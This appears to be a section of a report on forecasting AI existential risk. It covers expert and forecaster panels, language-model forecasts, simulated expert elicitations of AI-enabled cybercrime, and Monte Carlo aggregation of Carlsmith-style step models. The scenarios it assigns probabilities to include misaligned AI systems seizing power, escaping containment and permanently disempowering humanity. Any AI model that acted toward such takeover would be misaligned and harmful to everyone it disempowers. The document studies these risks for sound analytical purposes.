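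The economist admitted several flaws in the survey. Some respondents assumed that no other disaster would happen first and others didn't, which probably made the answers slightly too high. Respondents understood "alignment" in different ways. The survey did not accept ranges, although some respondents said a single number misrepresented their view. Seven respondents expected human-level AI only after 2070, but the contest was about a world in which it arrives earlier. The economist changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% to convert them to odds, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%. There is also a selection effect, since people who find AI alarming are more likely to spend years becoming experts on it. A later section covers the simulation the economist built from these answers.

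Modellers can also ask the experts which steps are worth asking about. The warning-shot tree in the previous section is based on this idea. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had experts propose intermediate events that would be most informative about the final outcome. Whether such events happen can be known within a few years, so people can start to find out who was right long before 2100.

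*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3% per year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Anyone can test whether a language model has those abilities, so the conditional question ties a change in the risk to something observable.

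### What panels of experts and forecasters say

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an early attempt to bring superforecasters and experts together on a large scale. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part between June and October 2022. They forecast many threats to humanity and deliberated in four stages. At the end, the experts' estimates of existential risk from AI were still roughly ten times as high as the superforecasters'.

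Participants may have disagreed because they didn't try hard enough. Some later complained online about careless answers, such as higher probabilities for an event by 2030 than for the same event by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller follow-up with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. They put in far more work, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried participants. The organisers found moderate evidence that neither low effort nor misunderstanding of the other side's arguments explained the disagreement. A modeller therefore can't count on a longer elicitation to produce a number everyone accepts.

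The institute now runs a standing panel called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *Introducing LEAP*, at its launch in 2025 it included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In May and June 2026, the panel considered the catastrophe described earlier, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years because of AI. The experts gave it a probability of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

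These figures can't simply replace Carlsmith's, because the two define catastrophe differently. Only LEAP's definition would include a catastrophe that kills a fifth of humanity and leaves the rest in charge, and only Carlsmith's would include a takeover that kills no one.

The gap between experts and superforecasters looks much smaller in LEAP than in the tournament, at least on other questions about AI. In the panel's first three surveys, superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, though they expected slightly less progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reported median probabilities of 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public for the smaller AI disaster described earlier, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

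An expert's profession doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. When the organisers compared the expert groups on the early questions, only 32 of 408 comparisons (8%) were statistically significant, not far above the 5% expected by chance. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025)* attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A parameter ensemble that used only the experts' best guesses would leave out each expert's own uncertainty.

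LEAP also shows how easily a question's wording can change what an answer means. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and corrected it after readers objected. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario may think it has almost no chance of winning a majority.

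### Putting the question to language models

Language models are much cheaper than experts and can be asked as often as needed. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard that collects forecasts of catastrophes from four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week, each model does its own research on the web and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts.

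On 10 September 2026, AIRO's probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The LEAP experts' figures for a similar question were lower at every date, and a third as high for 2050. AIRO's 6% is the median of four models' answers, which ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models must both have answered between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5's answer was therefore well below the other three, which the median alone does not show.

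AIRO also collects conditional estimates. Each model forecasts the best AI's score in six months on an index that combines many benchmarks, then estimates the risk if progress is faster than forecast. When the models assumed a capability level that they had given a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

Kauk asked many more models but gave them much less information. The 241 models, from 33 developers, had no web access and received a single prompt in English containing the extinction-or-disempowerment question from the researchers' survey. Kauk sent the prompt five times at every reasoning setting a model offered. This took 3,330 requests and cost about $35.

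The median estimate was 10%, but the typical estimate rose from 7% among the cheapest models to 13% among the most expensive, so a modeller could nearly double an input by choosing a more expensive model. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their best guesses, but it raised the upper end of the ranges they gave. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

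A chatbot's p(doom) from a single run also contains a good deal of random noise, which averaging several runs reduces. On a scale where 1 would mean that answers differ only because the models and settings differ, a single run scored 0.54 and the average of five runs scored 0.85.

The 10% from Kauk's models and the 6% from AIRO are compatible because the two estimates cover different outcomes. Kauk's has no deadline and includes disempowerment, while AIRO's counts only outcomes that involve deaths by 2050.

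### Simulated experts on cyber risk

A language model can also play the part of an expert in an elicitation. Murray and colleagues simulated five cybersecurity specialists, using detailed profiles generated with a language model's help. One was a "red team operator", who tests companies' defences by attacking them. For each profile, the language model analysed the benchmark task, proposed a range, checked for overconfidence and gave a final estimate. The researchers then averaged the five estimates. When they tried two benchmarks that measure similar skills, the results were within 3.6 percentage points of each other.

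In the ransomware study, the simulated experts' probabilities closely followed those of the nine human experts. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates of quantities, and their estimate of total risk was lower too. They were also less uncertain than the humans, especially about very capable AI.

Lorenz and Fritz ran more tests on simulated experts, beginning with questions that have known answers. They hid an AI agent's success rate on a security benchmark, showed the simulated experts how other agents had done, and asked them to estimate the missing figure. They tried five language models, each playing five experts. The two strongest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. Using the other agents' average success rate as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

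They then used those two models to repeat studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals were to succeed in developing malware with help from AI systems of different abilities. The human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's simulated panel differed from the first human panel by 5 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. Agreeing with experts who disagree this much is a weak test, but the simulated panels also gave higher probabilities for more capable AI, as both human panels had.

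The simulated panels' estimates were less reliable over longer periods. In a repeat of the ice-sheet study, both panels estimated about 65 mm of sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, one panel's median was 2.6 times the other's. Estimates of AI catastrophe by 2100 also cover a long period, and physics constrains them much less.

### Are the answers independent evidence?

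Some of the answers may be circular, because the models have probably learned from published expert surveys, and AIRO's models can look up more on the web. Once published, the models' own figures could also end up in the training data of later models.

The cyber tests partly answer this worry. Both human cyber studies came out after the two models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised the experts' answers. But when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI agents and the benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true success rates fell from above 0.9 to below zero on two of the three benchmarks. The models had done well largely because they already had some information about the agents, and nobody has comparable information about how a superintelligence would behave. AIRO's disagreement with LEAP shows that its models don't just copy the expert panel, though they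 could still be repeating more pessimistic writers. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data to see whether its answer changes.

Shared training data also makes a panel of language models less diverse than it looks. AIRO's four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Kauk found that models released since March 2026 agree more closely than older ones do, perhaps because they share more training data. In the ransomware questions that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, different roles played by the same model gave first answers 2.4 percentage points apart, while different models playing the same role gave first answers 4.8 points apart. After the simulated discussion, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models hardly changed.

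Five simulated experts from one model are therefore closer to one judge answering five times than to a panel of five. A modeller who treats their narrow spread as the real uncertainty will get a result that is too precise. Lorenz and Fritz recommend measuring uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and by the disagreement between different models. The simulated experts' stated ranges aren't a safe substitute, since they contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time in the benchmark tests.

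A good forecasting record may not carry over to risk models either. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But every step after the first in a chain like Carlsmith's is a conditional question, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these in a test about a year earlier. The specialists Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement but think the best superforecasters are still ahead.

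Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead readers who take it as a causal claim. For example, catastrophe might be more likely in worlds where governments pass emergency AI laws, because frightening incidents lead to such laws. The higher probability would be correct in an event tree, but it would be a bad reason to oppose the laws.

Language models, like people, are sensitive to wording. According to the briefing in the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment among those who pay is $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment when a victim pays. In both simulated panels, four of the five experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

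Reconvening a human panel to fix such a mistake could take months. But Lorenz and Fritz knew where to look because they could compare against human answers. Kauk's study used only one wording, so it can't show how much of the 10% depends on phrasing. Asking the same models about extinction alone, or about disempowerment by 2050, would be an easy way to start finding out.

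## What happens to the answer when every input is uncertain?

Experts rarely agree on the probability of a step, so a modeller has to carry the spread of their answers through the calculation. The choice of method can change the result by a factor of ten. Answers from a 2022 survey of 42 people produced a risk of AI catastrophe of 1.6%, 9.6% or 17.3%, depending on how the calculation handled the spread.

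### A case with two steps

Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps. The modeller doesn't know the probability of either, but thinks each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the two probabilities are independent, there are four equally likely cases:

| First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The mean of the products is 0.25 and the median is 0.09. Ignoring the uncertainty and multiplying the average values of the steps also gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the uncertainty lowers the median but doesn't change the mean. One low factor makes a product small, and a high factor can't make up for it, because multiplying by a probability never raises a number.

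Now suppose the two probabilities always move together, perhaps because both depend on how hard advanced AI is to control. The product is then either 0.01 or 0.81, and its mean is 0.41.

Both means follow from one identity:

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x,y)

E stands for the mean. The covariance, cov(x,y), measures how much two quantities move together. It is the average, over all cases, of the product of their differences from their own means. For independent inputs the covariance is zero, so the mean of their product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When the inputs move together, both are 0.4 above their means or both are 0.4 below. The product of the differences is 0.16 either way, so the covariance is 0.16 and the mean rises to 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

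The covariance here is between the modeller's errors, or whether a modeller who finds that one estimate is too low should expect the others to be too low as well. This differs from dependence between the events themselves, as when an arms race made two safeguards fail together. Each number in a chain like Carlsmith's already accounts for that dependence because it is conditional on the earlier steps.

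### The empty galaxy

The best-known attempt to put uncertainty into every step of an AI risk model took its method from a paper about extraterrestrial civilisations. In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody had seen any sign of other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. The Drake equation estimates how many detectable civilisations the galaxy contains by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation stays detectable. People who use their best guess for each factor often get a large number, which makes the lack of any sign seem like a paradox.

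Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from treating guesses as certain. In their simplest example, nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilisation arises around a given star. If every factor is exactly 0.1, the probability is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. They then let each factor lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with all values equally likely. The average factor is still 0.1 and the average number of civilisations still 100, but in a Monte Carlo simulation the galaxy was empty 21% of the time, because a few small factors can make civilisations extremely rare.

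In "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", Sandberg, Drexler and Ord collected published estimates of each factor in the Drake equation, then repeatedly picked one at random for each factor and multiplied them. Each result is a synthetic estimate, based on a combination that perhaps no scientist ever proposed. These estimates had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, but 30% were below one. When the researchers instead used ranges based on their own reading of the science, the mean was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and the probability of a value below one was 52%.

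Lumina, the company behind the Analytica software, rebuilt the calculation with those ranges and got a 48% chance of an empty galaxy, though it could not reproduce the published figures exactly. Changing the assumption about how often life begins gave results from 17% to 84%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on that assumption. Even with a 17% chance, an empty galaxy would not be very surprising.

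### Froolow's 5,000 combinations

Froolow, the pseudonymous health economist whose survey appeared in the previous section, applied the same method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Froolow wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation whose own central estimate was 15%, and slightly changed Carlsmith's six steps to match the contest question. The revised steps assume that human-level AI has been invented, and one of them excludes catastrophes that people cause on purpose.

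| Step, if all earlier steps happen | All 42 respondents | The 14 self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use human-level AI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI gets the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
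| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six (product) | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The figures for the steps are geometric means of odds. To add uncertainty, Froolow had a spreadsheet take one respondent's answer to the first question, another's answer to the second, and so on, then multiply the six answers. After 5,000 combinations, about half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The simple mean was about 9.6%. The geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, which Froolow used as the headline figure.

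The low results arise the same way as in the two-step case. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% can't raise that. Six answers of 60% would have given 4.7%. As a test, Froolow varied each of Carlsmith's original figures by at most 1%. The method then gave almost the same result as the original figures, so the effect depends on a wide spread of answers.

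The geometric mean of odds depends on a few extreme answers. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, it rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Some of the low results are less reassuring than they look. A respondent who expects somebody to order an AI to wipe out humanity gives a low answer on the third step, because an AI that follows such an order is not out of control. The calculation then returns a low risk despite that expectation.

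Part of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average, which has nothing to do with uncertainty either. In this survey, the geometric mean of odds gave a lot of weight to answers close to 100%. Multiplying the simple averages of the six steps gives 9.7% without any simulation. The simulation adds the shape of the distribution around the mean, but the mean itself has to match that product, apart from small differences due to chance and missing answers, because the simulation draws each step independently.

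### Does uncertainty make catastrophe less likely?

Froolow concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Many readers accepted that most combinations of the survey's answers give a low number, but they denied that this makes catastrophe less likely. The results support their objection because, if there is a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50%, those cases alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, which is more than 1.6%.

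One reader used coin flips to show that the geometric mean of two probabilities can give the wrong overall chance. If a fair coin lands heads, you flip a second coin that lands heads 99% of the time. If it lands tails, you flip one that lands heads 1% of the time. The overall chance that the second flip gives heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean of 99% and 1%. The geometric mean is 9.9% for heads and also 9.9% for tails, so the two chances would add up to only about 20%.

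This objection doesn't quite apply to Froolow, who took the geometric mean of odds rather than probabilities. The odds of heads are 99 in one case and 1/99 in the other, so their geometric mean is 1, which converts to the correct 50%. The reader therefore offered a lopsided example, in which a player wins only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads. The player's chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the game earns the player $5 on average, but a player who believed the 9% would refuse to play.

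This objection doesn't apply to the Fermi calculation, which estimates a different quantity. If the expected number of civilisations is *N*, the chance that there are none is about e^(−*N*). Sandberg and colleagues in effect average this chance over the possible values of *N*. The chance is practically zero if *N* is exactly 100, but if *N* is uncertain, even with a mean of 100, some of its possible values are below one. At those values the chance of an empty galaxy is more than a third, which raises the average. In the AI model, the product of the six steps is already the probability that people want to know, so its mean is the answer.

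*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, by the MTAIR team, explains the difference in terms of quantiles, the values below which a given share of a distribution lies. The Fermi question is how much of the distribution of *N* lies below one, a share that grows as uncertainty widens, whereas the AI question is about a mean.

Froolow's essay quotes an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails. The mean is five billion, but finding none would be unsurprising because it has a 50% chance of happening. A critic replied that if a coin flip sets the risk of extinction at either 3% or 33%, the risk is 18% until somebody sees how the coin landed.

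Froolow agreed that the choice of average decided whether the essay should change the Future Fund's betting odds, and kept only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds. Froolow saw the essay's main subject as the distribution, which no single figure can replace, and compared the situation to buying a house where the average yearly risk of fire is 10%. If one electrician's houses have a 50% chance of fire and all the others have a 1% chance, the buyer should find out who did the wiring rather than just insure against a 10% risk. Similarly, funders should pay for research into whether the risk from AI is high or low. Froolow thought the most useful first question was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower them.

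That advice works only if the spread corresponds to something people could discover. Any 10% risk can be described as an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or as a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. Both average to 10%, but further research looks much more valuable under the second description. The survey can't show which is closer to the truth, because respondents gave single numbers. Someone who thinks humanity's survival will depend on one future coin toss would answer 50%. Someone who thinks the problem is either nearly hopeless or nearly solved, but can't tell which, would also answer 50%, though research could change only this second person's answer.

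### MTAIR's curves

The MTAIR team saw the same fall in the median when it added uncertainty to its interactive version of Carlsmith's model. It used the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers, and handled each of the six questions like this:

1. Convert every reviewer's probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A probability of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6.
2. Fit a bell curve to the log-odds. Its centre is the reviewers' median, and its variance matches theirs.
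3. Convert the curve back to probabilities. The result is a logit-normal distribution, which always stays between 0% and 100%.

Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value from each of the six distributions and multiplies the values together. The distributions are second-order, like the curves fitted to a single expert's range in the previous section, but their width represents disagreement between people.

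The six curves differ a lot in how spread out they are. The reviewers' answers range almost evenly from 0% to 100% on whether the kind of systems Carlsmith describes will be feasible in time, but cluster near 100% on whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Asking another reviewer would probably tell a modeller little about this last step, but that reviewer could disagree with almost anyone about the first step.

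In the combined distribution, half of the probability lies below 1% and a tenth lies above 15%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* interprets this as an even chance that an expert would put the risk below 1%, but it reports a median of 9.15% among the reviewers. Part of this gap probably arises because the simulation draws the six answers separately, so it describes synthetic reviewers rather than real ones.

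The team also started from Carlsmith's own figures and gradually widened the distribution around each one. With no spread, the result is Carlsmith's 5%. At the widest setting on the team's graph, the median is about 0.75%, but the mean is only slightly lower than 5%, because a longer tail of very high results offsets the many low ones. The mean falls slightly because the program keeps each input's median fixed, and an input with a median of 80% has more room to spread down than up. If the program keeps the inputs' means fixed instead, the mean result does not fall.

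The median is the wrong measure of risk because it can change when people become less certain, even if the danger stays the same. Greater uncertainty lowers the median in a model where catastrophe requires every step to happen, and raises it in a model where survival requires every step, as the next section explains. The MTAIR team recommends reducing the distribution to its mean when somebody has to make a decision. Until then, the distribution's width indicates how far new information might move the estimate.

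### Aida and Bjorn

All these simulations treat the inputs as independent. The MTAIR team doubts that the covariances are zero, but its model leaves them out. Another reader of Froolow's essay used two imaginary experts to show how much assuming independence can matter. Aida gives each of the six steps a 10% chance, so her total is one in a million. Bjorn gives each step a 99% chance, so his total is 94%.

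The simple mean of Aida's and Bjorn's totals is 47%. If a program instead chooses Aida's or Bjorn's answer at random for each step, the average step has a probability of 54.5% and the mean of the products is 2.6%. Only two of the 64 possible mixtures match what either expert believes. The 47% and 2.6% are both simple means, so the drop is due entirely to mixing. The geometric mean of odds of the two totals is lower still, at 0.4%. This method keeps each expert's answers together but gives Aida's tiny total much more influence than a simple mean does.

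The 47% comes from assuming that either Aida or Bjorn is right about every step, but nobody knows which. The first step then has a 54.5% chance. If it happens, that is strong evidence that the person who is right is Bjorn, who expected it, rather than Aida, who gave it only a 10% chance. The second step therefore has a 91% chance. If that happens too, the third step has a 98% chance, and each of the last three has about 99%. Multiplying these six numbers gives 47%. A program that mixes the answers uses 54.5% at every step, as if the earlier steps gave no evidence about who is right.

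Mixing would be reasonable if Aida's view of one step had no bearing on whether she was right about the others. For example, she might understand commercial incentives better than Bjorn, while he knows more about containing an AI. Real respondents' views of the different steps are probably partly related.

Froolow checked by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and then averaging the 42 totals:

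| | Answers mixed between respondents | Each respondent's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Simple mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |

Keeping each respondent's answers together nearly doubled the simple mean and brought it slightly above the Future Fund's 15%. The comparison isn't exact, since some respondents skipped questions.

Froolow called correlation the strongest argument against using the method for AI risk, but offered several replies. Answers to different questions were more correlated than chance would explain, but mostly on the question about how hard it is to build safe systems. Merging closely related steps, which cut the model from six steps to four, left the geometric mean of odds almost unchanged. Froolow also argued that an error of about 50% is tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more. Froolow thought 0.4% was the better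 summary of Aida's and Bjorn's estimates. The simple mean would be about 47% whether Aida's total was one in a hundred or one in a million, so it barely reflects how confident she is.

These replies support the claim that many combinations give a low risk, but they don't justify using 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. A factor-of-two difference in the headline figure may be tolerable, but Froolow's check changed only how the answers were combined, not how they were averaged. Changing both raises the estimate from 1.6% to 17.3%.

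Whether to keep each person's answers together depends on why they are correlated. Some people may give high answers to everything because they are gloomy, in which case mixing answers from different people removes a bias. Others may give high answers because they expect AI to become very capable very quickly, which would make several steps more likely at once. Mixing their answers loses that coherent view. The survey didn't record people's reasons, so we can't distinguish the two cases.

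Correlation may be less of a problem for the Fermi paradox than for AI risk. Sandberg and colleagues also treat their factors as uncorrelated, but the Drake equation was meant to separate independent groups of factors. They tested two possible links between the factors, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts affecting many planets, and found only modest effects. In a model of AI risk, the same unknown facts about how AI systems learn could affect almost every step.

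### Building dependence into the model

The simplest way to preserve dependence between inputs is to draw all the inputs for a run from one person's answers, as the cybercrime modellers in the first section do. But this requires people who have answered every question, so it can't be used when one input comes from crime statistics, another from an expert panel and a third from a language model.

A copula is a more general tool. It is a mathematical function that joins separate distributions into one, so a modeller can make the inputs move together without changing the distribution of any single input. The most common type uses bell curves:

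1. Choose a correlation between −1 and 1, say 0.5.
2. Draw a pair of values from two bell curves with that correlation.
3. Convert each value to a percentile. A value in the middle of its bell curve becomes the 50th percentile.
4. For each input, use the value at that percentile of its own distribution.

In the two-step case, a percentile below 50 gives a probability of 10% and one above 50 gives 90%. With a correlation of 0.5, the two inputs are both low or both high two-thirds of the time. The mean of their product is then 30%, compared with 25% if the inputs are independent and 41% if they always move together.

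A longer chain is much more sensitive to the same correlation. The table shows the mean probability of catastrophe when every step is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 and every pair of steps has the same correlation:

| Number of steps | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Always move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 41% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 8.5% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 17% |

Assuming independence understates the mean by about a sixth with two steps, but by a factor of more than five with six steps and more than thirty with ten. Correlation therefore matters more as a modeller adds steps to make a model more detailed.

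Adding steps also makes the correlations harder to specify, because each new input needs a correlation with every existing one. Two inputs have one correlation, six have 15, and the 23 variables in AMTAIR's version of Carlsmith's argument have 253. A modeller also can't choose each correlation independently. If B has a correlation of 0.9 with both A and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62.

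Survey data give only rough estimates of the correlations. With 42 respondents, a measured correlation near zero has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.3. With ten reviewers, the margin would be about twice as wide. Experts could estimate the correlations directly, but few people have a clear idea of how strongly their error about commercial incentives should correlate with their error about containment.

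Even a complete list of correlations between pairs may not determine the answer. Suppose three steps each have a probability that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the number of high values is always odd, any two of the values are independent, yet the mean of the product is 18.9%. If the number is always even, any two are still independent, but the mean is 6.1%. If all three are independent, the mean is 12.5%. A Gaussian copula would give 12.5% in all three cases, because it can represent only correlations between pairs.

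Modellers can avoid estimating a correlation for every pair of inputs by assuming that the inputs are correlated only because they share a cause, such as the difficulty of controlling advanced AI. Each simulation run first draws a value for that difficulty and then shifts all the inputs accordingly. For a model with six steps, the modeller estimates six numbers, one for how strongly the shared cause affects each step, instead of 15 correlations. If the steps also depend on how well governments respond to early accidents, the modeller has to estimate six more numbers and decide whether governments would respond better or worse when the technical problem is harder.

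## How much does the answer depend on the structure of the model?

Suppose a catastrophe needs six steps, and each has a 60% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of catastrophe is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Now suppose instead that survival needs six safeguards, and each has a 60% chance of holding if the earlier ones have held. The chance that all six hold is also 4.7%, so the chance of catastrophe is 95.3%.

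Changing the inputs rarely has such a large effect. Raising the probability of every step in the first model from 60% to 70% gives an answer of 11.8%. Reaching 95.3% would require a probability of 99.2% at every step.

### Same events, different events

A modeller can rewrite the six-step model as a list of ways to survive. The sequence stops at the first step 40% of the time, at the second 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4), and at the remaining four 14.4%, 8.6%, 5.2% and 3.1% of the time. These figures add up to a 95.3% chance of survival, which leaves the same 4.7% chance of catastrophe. The two versions always agree if they use exact probabilities for the same events.

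People who think about survival usually don't do this conversion. Instead, they list things that have to go well, such as having enough time or competent regulators, and estimate the probability of each. If both lists were complete and every probability exact, they would give the same chance of catastrophe. But 60% sounds like a moderate answer to almost any question, so someone who gives it to every item on both lists won't notice that the two resulting estimates of the risk contradict each other.

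The two kinds of model differ more in their medians than in their means. In the previous section's two-step case, each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and the chance of catastrophe has a mean of 25% and a median of 9%. If survival instead requires two safeguards to hold, with the same uncertainty about each, the chance of catastrophe has a mean of 75% and a median of 91%. A modeller who was sure that every probability was 0.5 would get 25% and 75%, the same as the means, so the wider gap between the medians comes from the uncertainty.

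Medians can be inconsistent even when the events are the same. The two-step sequence can stop at the first step, stop at the second, or end in catastrophe. The mean probabilities of these endings are 50%, 25% and 25%, which add up to 100%, but the medians are 50%, 9% and 9%, which add up to 68%. Adding the medians of the two safe endings gives a 59% chance of survival, which might suggest a 41% risk, although the median risk is 9%.

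### Soares: survival needs many things to go right

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI alignment, gave the three steps in Carlsmith's shorter argument probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. They multiply to 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. Most of that gap comes from the different probabilities, but Soares also objected to the argument's structure, in which any one of several things going right is enough to prevent catastrophe.

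Soares illustrated the alternative with three requirements for humanity to survive to 2070: it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), alignment is fairly easy (75%), and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares chose the figures only to show how someone trying to be reasonably uncertain could end up with a high estimate of risk.

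Carlsmith replied that none of the three is strictly necessary. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If there were still a 30% chance of survival when at least one requirement was missing, the overall chance of survival would be 46%, about twice what it would be if all three were necessary.

Soares later gave a longer list of things that have to go right and put the chance of ruin above 90%. In his view, some way of using AI to protect the world has to exist, and a leading developer has to know about it and have time to carry it out. Researchers have to foresee every lethal problem, partly without an advanced system to study. The developer's managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under intense pressure, and nobody may leak the technology.

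Soares did not multiply separate probabilities for these requirements, because they are correlated. A society competent enough to meet one would be more likely to meet the others. Adding more requirements can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that Soares is wrong about how competent humanity will be. The estimate therefore depends less on the length of the list and more on a single judgement about competence.

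### Routes to safety that nobody planned

A list of requirements for survival can also leave out ways humanity might survive by luck. The philosopher Leonard Dung describes a world with many superhuman AI systems, most of them misaligned. Humans have lost control of some, but each system that tries to seize power has to contend with the others. Dung compares this to human society, where no person has yet caused an existential catastrophe because no individual is capable of it, and those who might want to cause one struggle to organise in large groups.

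This safety may not last. The AI systems could fight rather than bargain, or one of them could find a weapon that kills everyone before the others react. But this kind of safety doesn't require a careful developer, a solution to alignment or a competent government, so it doesn't fit Soares's list.

Carlsmith suggested other routes. AI systems might do what their developers train them to do, and developers could test new systems in limited settings and withdraw them when something goes wrong. A disaster might also force governments to act. Carlsmith imagined an AI that kills 50 million people before anyone stops it, and expected the response to include research bans and threats to bomb large computing centres.

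Soares agreed that such a disaster might change people's minds but doubted that it would happen. An AI would have to be powerful enough to kill 50 million people but too weak to kill everyone, and Soares expected capabilities to pass through that range quickly. For smaller disasters, Soares pointed to the coronavirus pandemic, which cost about $10 trillion without leading to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this comparison fairly compelling but noted that much smaller accidents at nuclear plants had provoked strong reactions.

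Much of the argument about structure is therefore about facts. If an early disaster would probably lead to an effective ban, the model should include that as a separate way to survive. Including it adds almost nothing if capabilities will pass through the dangerous range in a few weeks. Modelers can't settle either question by choosing to list disasters or safeguards.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

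Soares also argued that long chains give low answers whatever they are about. If people try to sound reasonably unsure about each of *n* steps, they will give each one a probability near 50%, and the product will be near 1 in 2ⁿ. Three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, which made Soares suspect that it came mostly from the format.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an online explanation of the idea, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets put his chance of nomination at 75%. Silver's original figures for the last two stages implied 25%.

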